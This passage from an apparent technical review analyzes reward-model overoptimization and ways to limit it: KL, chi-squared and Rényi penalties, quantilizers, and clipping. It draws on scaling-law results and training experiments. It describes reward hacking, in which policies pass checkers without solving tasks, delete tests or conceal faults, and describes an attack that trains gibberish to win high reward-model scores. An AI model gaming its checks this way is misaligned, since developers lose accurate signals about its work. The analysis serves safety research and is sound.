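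The experiment is weaker evidence about the theorems than it appears. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light, as an exponential distribution's is. The heavier tail appeared in the trained policy's outputs, whereas Theorem 1 requires a heavy tail under the reference distribution. The experiment also scored responses without their prompts, which is not how developers use a reward model. However, a KL penalty of the usual form did not keep the policy away from the reward model's errors in this experiment.

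### True reward that rises and then falls

Optimizing a reward model can do harm even if every tail is light. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labeled. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

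Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

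Independent normal noise in the proxy can't cause this fall, because with such noise utility rises by a fixed fraction of every gain in proxy reward. Gao and his co-authors therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

Kwa and his co-authors reach a similar view from their own results. If reward models are light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors allow utility to keep growing, the fall in utility must come from dependence between error and utility. They suggest that policies optimized for high error produce answers with features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the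 open ones did not.

Optimizing a proxy can reduce true utility even when the error has a light tail, if the error and the utility are dependent. Suppose a feature of an answer, $z$, has a standard normal distribution under the reference. The proxy is $U = z$ and the true utility is $V = z - z^2/4$, so a small increase in $z$ helps and a large one hurts. The error is $z^2/4$, which has a light tail. The best policy under a KL penalty shifts the mean of $z$ to some value $m$, with a divergence of $m^2/2$ nats, and changes average utility by $m - m^2/4$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, then $m = \sqrt{2}\,d$ and the change is $\sqrt{2}\,d - d^2/2$, which is exactly the form of the best-of-$n$ formula.

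| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | −3 |

In this example, a KL budget works if the designers set it near 2 nats, but at 18 nats the policy is well below the reference. The designers could not find the peak from the proxy's scores.

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on people's comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold score. The usual correction for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have worsened it. Policies therefore probably exploit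 other features besides excess length.

How large the KL budget should be depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

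$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the light-tailed guarantee again. The second term comes from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average. If every answer suited every prompt, the ceiling would be 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Past about 7 nats in the first case and 13 in the second, a larger budget can't raise it.

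One test of how the gold score depends on the amount of data, $M$, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, while a linear function of $M$ fitted badly. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The theory gives a ceiling but doesn't explain why the score falls after the peak, because its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing that proxy never lowers the average true reward.

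Retraining the reward model on fresh data also helps. If developers do this $k$ times on the way to a distance $d$, Gao's formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, assuming that the constants are the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to $d$.

### Pass/fail rewards

Automatic checkers for mathematics and code often give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Such a reward is bounded, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply. A KL divergence of $D$ nats can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is about 0.07 at 0.01 nats. At 2 nats this bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, so it no longer limits the error.

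Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and passes the checker without solving it once in 10,000. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so 99 percent of its passing attempts don't solve the problem, whatever the penalty weight. With a KL budget of 9.2 nats, the policy can pass every time, but it solves the problem in only 1 percent of attempts. With the same budget, a policy trained on a perfect checker would solve it in 71 percent.

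The checker in this example is wrong about only one attempt in 10,000. It would look almost perfect in a test on the reference's ordinary attempts, yet the policy trained on it falls 70 percentage points short of the best policy within the same KL limit. A low average error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, even with a KL limit.

Honest solutions did become 10,000 times more common, so the developers are better off if a hack does no more harm than a failed attempt. If the hack deletes the tests or conceals a fault, they may be much worse off. Hacks make up a smaller share of passes on easier tasks. If the reference solves the problem one time in ten, only about one pass in a thousand is a hack. On hard tasks, actual training may do worse than the theoretical optimum, since a run with 100,000 attempts would produce about ten hacks and probably no honest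 solution to learn from.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues review earlier work in which language models acting as judges gave high scores to short phrases, or even a single punctuation mark, and in which malformed text exposed weaknesses in the model-based verifiers used in training.

### Limits on each step and limits on the total distance

Aouad and colleagues describe a divergence budget relative to a reference policy as the consensus recipe against overoptimization, but training algorithms don't require one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first developed for tasks with a checkable answer, has two limits. One clips the ratio between the new policy's token probabilities and those of the policy that generated the latest answers. The other is a KL penalty relative to a fixed reference, and setting its weight to zero removes it. The gibberish attack used GRPO without the KL penalty, and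 in one run the average score rose from −18 to 44 with the clipping still in place.

Clipping limits how fast a policy changes, but many small changes in the same direction add up. If each update shifts a normal distribution by 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence between consecutive policies is 0.005 nats. After 100 updates, the distribution has moved 10 standard deviations and diverged from the starting point by 50 nats. Gao and his co-authors saw this quadratic growth in divergence when they trained without a KL penalty.

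They left the penalty out of nearly all their reinforcement learning experiments because it had raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent policy. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, and they don't know why.

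### Rewards without a ceiling

Rewards measured directly in the world are more likely to have heavy tails than the scores of a neural network. Kwa and his co-authors give the example of a trading agent rewarded with its profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. A ratio whose denominator can come close to zero may also have heavy tails. Suppose an agent's reward is the speed of a program, measured as one divided by its running time in seconds, and the measured time is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance of a reward above $x$ is then $1/x$, so the average reward is infinite. If a faulty timer occasionally reported a time near zero, those errors could dominate the reward.

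Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, and designers of agents that play Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. When the reward is profit, clipping creates a new error. If a trading agent's reward can't fall below −10, a trade that loses 1,000 gets the same reward as one that loses 10, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the larger loss. Clipping is safe only when the extreme values are mistakes, so a designer who can't tell a real windfall from an accounting error can't tell whether clipping is safe.

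## Limits on the probability ratio instead of the KL divergence

The KL divergence fails on heavy-tailed errors because the cost of an action grows only with the logarithm of its probability ratio. In the Pareto example with t = 1,000,000, the policy makes errors above a million $10^{13}$ times as likely as they are under the reference, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

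$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1.$$

For the same policy it is about 100 million.

A quantilizer limits the ratio directly. With $q = 0.001$, no action becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under the reference. In the worst case, the quantilizer ranks actions by error alone and keeps only those with errors above 10. These errors average 15, which is 13.5 more than the reference average of 1.5. Taylor's optimality result, applied to the error instead of the proxy reward, implies that no policy with the same cap can have a higher average error. Taylor's cost bound, which does not depend on the shape of the tail, would allow an average of 1,500.

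The table compares these policies, with the quantilizer and best-of-$n$ both ranking by error alone.

| Policy | Rise in average error | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto example, t = 1,000 | 15 | $10^{7}$ | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Pareto example, t = 1,000,000 | 15 | $10^{13}$ | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 13.5 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 |
| Best of 1,000 | 12.0 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |

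The quantilizer has a smaller average error than the second Pareto policy, even though its KL divergence is more than 20,000 times as large. The quantilizer's average error cannot rise further unless $q$ changes, whereas the Pareto construction can reach any average error within the same KL budget.

### What a unit of probability costs

Suppose a policy moves a little probability onto an action with error $t$, and the action's probability ratio becomes $R$. Each unit of probability moved adds about $t$ to the expected error, about $\ln R$ to the KL divergence, and about $R$ to the chi-squared divergence. In the Pareto example, $R$ is $10t^2$, so as $t$ grows, the increase in chi-squared divergence grows faster than the error, and the increase in KL divergence grows far more slowly.

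Total variation distance penalizes departures from the reference least, since it measures only how much probability moves. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on it does worse than a KL limit even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Their Theorem 2 is about the policy with the highest expected utility within a total variation limit. Any action that this policy makes more likely than the reference does must be optimal, meaning that no other action available at that moment leads to higher expected utility.

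Suppose the best policy within the limit raises the probability of a suboptimal action above its reference value. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from that action to an optimal one reduces the distance from the reference by $\varepsilon$ at the first action, because its probability was above the reference, and adds at most $\varepsilon$ at the second. The new policy is still within the limit and earns more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best.

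If the optimal behavior is dangerous, an agent under such a limit will move as much probability to that behavior as the limit allows. A trading agent allowed to move a tenth of its probability would make the crash trade at least one time in ten, even if the reference never made it. This failure doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. Even if errors are normally distributed, the agent can put a tenth of its probability on arbitrarily large ones.

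### The chi-squared bound

A limit on the chi-squared divergence bounds the average error whenever the error has a finite variance under the reference. Let $\mu$ be the reference's average error. Since the probabilities of both distributions add up to one, subtracting $\mu$ from every error changes nothing, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)(X-\mu)\right].$$

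The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X)\;\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The Pareto error has a variance of 0.75. A chi-squared limit of 1 therefore allows the average error to rise by at most 0.87, and a limit of 0.01 allows 0.087. For limits up to 3, some policy reaches the bound exactly. At a limit of 3, this policy multiplies the probability of each action by $2X - 2$, which doubles the average error from 1.5 to 3. For the quantilizer above, the bound on the rise is 27.4, about twice the true worst case.

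The bound also holds for harm, but it is much weaker than a cap on the probability ratio when the harm is rare and enormous. In the trading example, damage has a standard deviation of about 1,000 under the human reference. A chi-squared limit of 9, the divergence of the 0.1-quantilizer, lets the agent make the crash trade 0.3 percent of the time, for an average damage of about 3,000 per trade. The 0.1-quantilizer does an average damage of 10, and the worst policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer does about 203,000.

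If the error has infinite variance, the chi-squared limit fails in the same way as the KL limit. For example, if the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-1.5}$, the average error is 3 but the variance is infinite. A policy that produces errors above $10^{12}$ with probability $10^{-11}$ then raises the average error by about 30, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.0001.

### Rényi orders and the moments they need

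The Rényi divergences form a family that contains all of these limits except total variation. For an order $\alpha$ above 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{\alpha}\right].$$

As the order falls to 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and as the order goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For a fixed pair of distributions, it never decreases as the order rises. A quantilizer has the same divergence, $\ln(1/q)$, at every order, because it uses a single ratio for everything it keeps. (This ignores an action that straddles the cutoff.)

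Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound for each order:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu \;\le\; e^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|X-\mu|^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

It is useful only if the average on the right is finite. That average is a moment of the error, and its power depends on the order:

| Rényi order | Power of the error whose average must be finite | Power-law tails $x^{-a}$ covered |
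|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | a above 11 |
| 1.5 | 3 | a above 3 |
| 2 | 2 | a above 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | a above 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.11 | a above 1.11 |
| infinite (a cap on the ratio) | 1 | a above 1 |

The Pareto error has $a = 3$, so a limit on the divergence bounds the average error only at orders above 1.5. At order 1.2, the policy with t = 1,000,000 has a divergence of 0.02 nats, and larger thresholds bring it closer to zero. At order 2, the divergence is 18.4 nats. Choosing an order therefore requires a guess about the tail of the reward error. A cap on the ratio requires the weakest guess, that the average error is finite.

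### The best policy under a Rényi limit

In their paper on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues work out which policy earns the most proxy reward within a Rényi limit. They assume that the reward has the finite moment that Hölder's inequality requires. Let $\rho$ be the policy's probability ratio for an action. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the two constraints, on total probability and on divergence, into prices $s$ and $\lambda$. The best ratio for each action is then the one that maximizes

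$$(U-s)\,\rho-\lambda\,\rho^{\alpha}.$$

If $U$ is at most $s$, the best ratio is zero. Otherwise, setting the derivative to zero gives a ratio proportional to $(U-s)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\big(U(a)-s\big)_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The threshold $s$ is whatever number uses up the budget exactly. If the budget is large enough for the policy to choose only actions with the maximum reward, it does that instead.

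If one action's reward is 10 above the threshold and another's is 1,000 above it, the policy at order 2 raises the second action's probability 100 times as much as the first's. The factor is 4.6 at order 4 and 1.7 at order 10. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and both actions get the same ratio, which makes the policy a quantilizer. A KL penalty with $\beta = 10$ would raise the second action's probability $10^{43}$ times as much as the first's. Extreme rewards have less influence here because the ratio grows as a power of the reward above the threshold instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation for this, but it only removes actions below the threshold.

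The result applies to a fixed budget, and a fixed penalty is less safe. A policy that always picks an action with an error above $t$ has the same divergence, $-\ln \bar F(t)$, at every order. With the Pareto error, $t = 1{,}000$ and a penalty weight of 10, the penalty is 207 units of reward and the gain is about 1,500, as with KL. A Rényi penalty therefore leaves the objective without a maximum when the error is heavy-tailed. It does penalize the first steps toward a rare action much more. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1 percent produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and an order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats, although making the action certain produces 13.8 nats in both cases. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence, without the logarithm, avoids the problem if the error's variance is finite. The error then can't add more than the variance divided by $4\beta$ to the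 objective, relative to its average under the reference.

### The reward guarantee and best-of-n

Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for sub-Weibull rewards, whose chance of exceeding $x$ is at most about $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. Normal tails correspond to $\theta = 2$ and exponential tails to $\theta = 1$. Values below 1 are heavy. If the reward, measured from its average under the reference, has scale $C$ on this definition, then every policy satisfies

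$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\;\le\;C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

where $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant that depends on the order and the tail. A fixed Rényi budget thus rules out unlimited proxy reward for tails such as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, which defeat any KL budget.

The assumption excludes every power law, including the Pareto error, because a power-law tail eventually exceeds $e^{-x^\theta}$ for any positive $\theta$. Financial returns, a common example of heavy tails, may therefore fall outside the theorem. Hölder's inequality still covers power laws if the order is high enough.

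The constants are also large. For the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, order 2 and a budget of 1 nat, the guarantee limits the rise to about 2,000, whereas the chi-squared bound limits it to 5.9. The guarantee is tighter above about 16 nats, because it grows as a power of the budget while the chi-squared bound grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues list the sharpness of their constants as an open question.

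Best-of-$n$ sampling fits the same framework. Its divergence at order $\alpha$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

which never exceeds $\ln n$. For $n = 100$ this is 3.92 nats at order 2, close to the 3.62 nats of KL, because no action gets a ratio above 100. For sub-Weibull rewards, the guarantee then limits the gain to the order of $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-$n$ doesn't show severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards. That is a statement about the size of the proxy reward. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues still applies to utility. If errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, keeping only actions above a proxy-reward threshold gains less and less utility as the threshold rises, and in the limit none. A cap limits how much error the optimizer can collect, but it can't make the selected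 actions good.

### Training with higher Rényi orders

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in the training runs where true utility had risen and then collapsed under a KL penalty. They first trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ordinary chat data. The proxy reward came from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on a public dataset of human preferences, and they raised its scores to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10. If the original scores have normal-like tails, a power of 8 produces a tail with $\theta = 1/4$.

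They then trained with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps on 50,000 prompts, using every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10. The penalty weight was 1 throughout. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored answers to 128 prompts not used in training.

At orders 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and then leveled off, instead of collapsing as it had under KL with powers of 6 and above. It also kept increasing with the proxy score.

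The researchers repeated the comparison at orders 1, 2 and 4 with the attack that trains a policy to exploit a top-ranked reward model. At orders 2 and 4, the target score and an independent model's score tended to rise together and then stabilize. The upper tail of the target scores was also lighter than under KL, especially at order 4.

These results fit the theory, but they may have another explanation. Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so a weight of 1 is a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1. The higher orders may have done better partly because they held the policy closer to its starting point. A KL penalty with a larger weight would test this, but the experiments didn't include one. The researchers also made a second kind of heavy tail by adding random noise to the reward. The curves were stable there too, but the published results cover only orders 2, 4, 6,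 8 and 10, with no KL run for comparison.

Raising scores to a power is an artificial change, and it matters for comparing limits because it keeps the scores in the same order. A quantilizer or best-of-$n$ would choose exactly the same answers at powers 1 and 10. The damage under KL came from the size of the scores, since their ranking stayed the same. Natural heavy-tailed errors would usually change the ranking too, by putting bad answers at the top. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim that the original reward model is heavy-tailed.

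The judge is itself a model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. In the attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, two models from that family gave optimized gibberish higher scores than good answers. If the proxy and the judge overrate the same answers, the judge's score could level off while quality falls. Human ratings of the final policies would be a better test.

### Chi-squared limits and thin data

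*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also arrives at the chi-squared divergence, but without assuming heavy-tailed reward errors. It considers a developer who has a fixed set of human comparisons between answers drawn from the reference. These answers cover some possible behavior well and some badly, so a policy can drift toward behavior where the learned reward is mostly guesswork.

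A coverage coefficient measures how well the data cover a policy. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's answers, and it equals one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $e$ under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error under a policy with coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ to at most $e\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$. Suppose $e = 0.1$ and a policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 10 percent. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but the coefficient is about 10,000, so the average error can be as large as 10.

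Without protection against poorly covered answers, the number of comparisons a method needs grows with the largest coefficient of any policy it might choose. Zhu and colleagues earlier proved this for two standard methods, PPO and DPO, in a simplified setting. With protection, the number needed to match a given policy grows only with that policy's coefficient, and the learned policy is never much worse than the reference.

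Huang and colleagues get this protection by changing one line of DPO, which trains a policy directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio to represent the reward. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm with a function that has the effect of penalizing a mixture of the chi-squared and KL divergences. They call it the first practical, general-purpose method for such data that is provably robust to overoptimization.

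The guarantee assumes that the true reward is bounded and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards. It therefore addresses errors from having too few comparisons. When preferences don't come from a single reward, the paper proves that a guarantee of this strength is impossible and offers a weaker one for a version trained by self-play.

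### Limiting the states visited

A penalty on the divergence between action distributions can miss a large change in which states the agent visits. Suppose an episode has a thousand steps, and on the first step an agent opens a door that the reference opens one time in a thousand, then behaves exactly as the reference would in the room behind it. The average divergence per action is 0.007 nats. But the agent spends nearly all its time in a room where the reference spends 0.1 percent of its time, and the divergence between their state distributions is about 6.9 nats.

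According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) showed that a KL penalty between action distributions can be ineffective, and proposed instead regularizing the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state. Kwa and colleagues reply that their own result exposes a weakness of KL itself, which remains when the penalty applies to states. If the reference policy spends $10^{-18}$ of its time in a state with a reward error above a million, another policy can raise that share to one part in 100,000 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

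The two proposals solve different problems, and Kosoy's quantilal control combines them by penalizing the largest ratio between the share of time the policy spends in a state and the share the reference spends there.

### Clipping the reward

A designer can also keep the KL limit and remove the heavy tail from the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If the designer clips the Pareto reward at 10, the policy with t = 1,000,000 gains less than 0.0001 instead of 15.

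Clipping removes little of the true reward when its tail is only mildly heavy, and much more when the tail is very heavy. If the Pareto values are real profits, clipping at 10 removes 0.3 percent of the average profit under the reference. If the tail falls as $x^{-1.5}$ instead, the same clip removes 21 percent. Kwa and colleagues note that the rewards in standard language-model training are unbounded, so clipping them could itself introduce misspecification.

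Quantilizers don't need clipping for this purpose. They use only the ranking of actions, so any rescaling that keeps the ranking leaves them unchanged. Clipping gives the same reward to every action whose reward was above the limit, so a quantilizer that has to choose among those actions loses any information in their order.

### When the reference is wrong

Stricter limits make a mistaken reference less dangerous without correcting it. Suppose again that people never perform some harmful act, that the model gives it a small probability, and that its proxy reward is far above everything else. With a budget of 6.91 nats, an optimizer can perform it this often:

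| Limit of 6.91 nats | Model's probability 1 in a million | Model's probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 55% | 36.5% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.2% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Cap on the ratio (q = 0.001) | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

Higher orders reduce the harm, and improving the model helps more at higher orders, but every entry should be zero. None of the limits in the table rules out the example that Cohen and colleagues use to show that a policy can be close to a model and infinitely far from people. In that example, the policy and the model are identical, so the divergence between them is zero at every order, yet both sometimes do what people never do.

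Their theorem about unprecedented events also holds when the limit is on the probability ratio. The proof shows that the Bayesian imitator gives every sequence of later actions at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. This bounds the largest probability ratio as well as the average log ratio, so the bound in nats is the same for every order of Rényi divergence. The pessimistic imitator avoids the problem because it changes the reference.

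A cap on the ratio does help when the KL budget is too small to let the agent follow an unlikely plan every time. In the example of the exchange that closes without warning, the imitator assigns a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that traders will then maximize their account balance. A KL budget of 6.91 nats lets an agent follow that plan in about 36 percent of closures, while a cap of 1,000 on the ratio allows it in one closure in a million. A KL budget of 20.8 nats, or the corresponding cap on the ratio, allows it every time.
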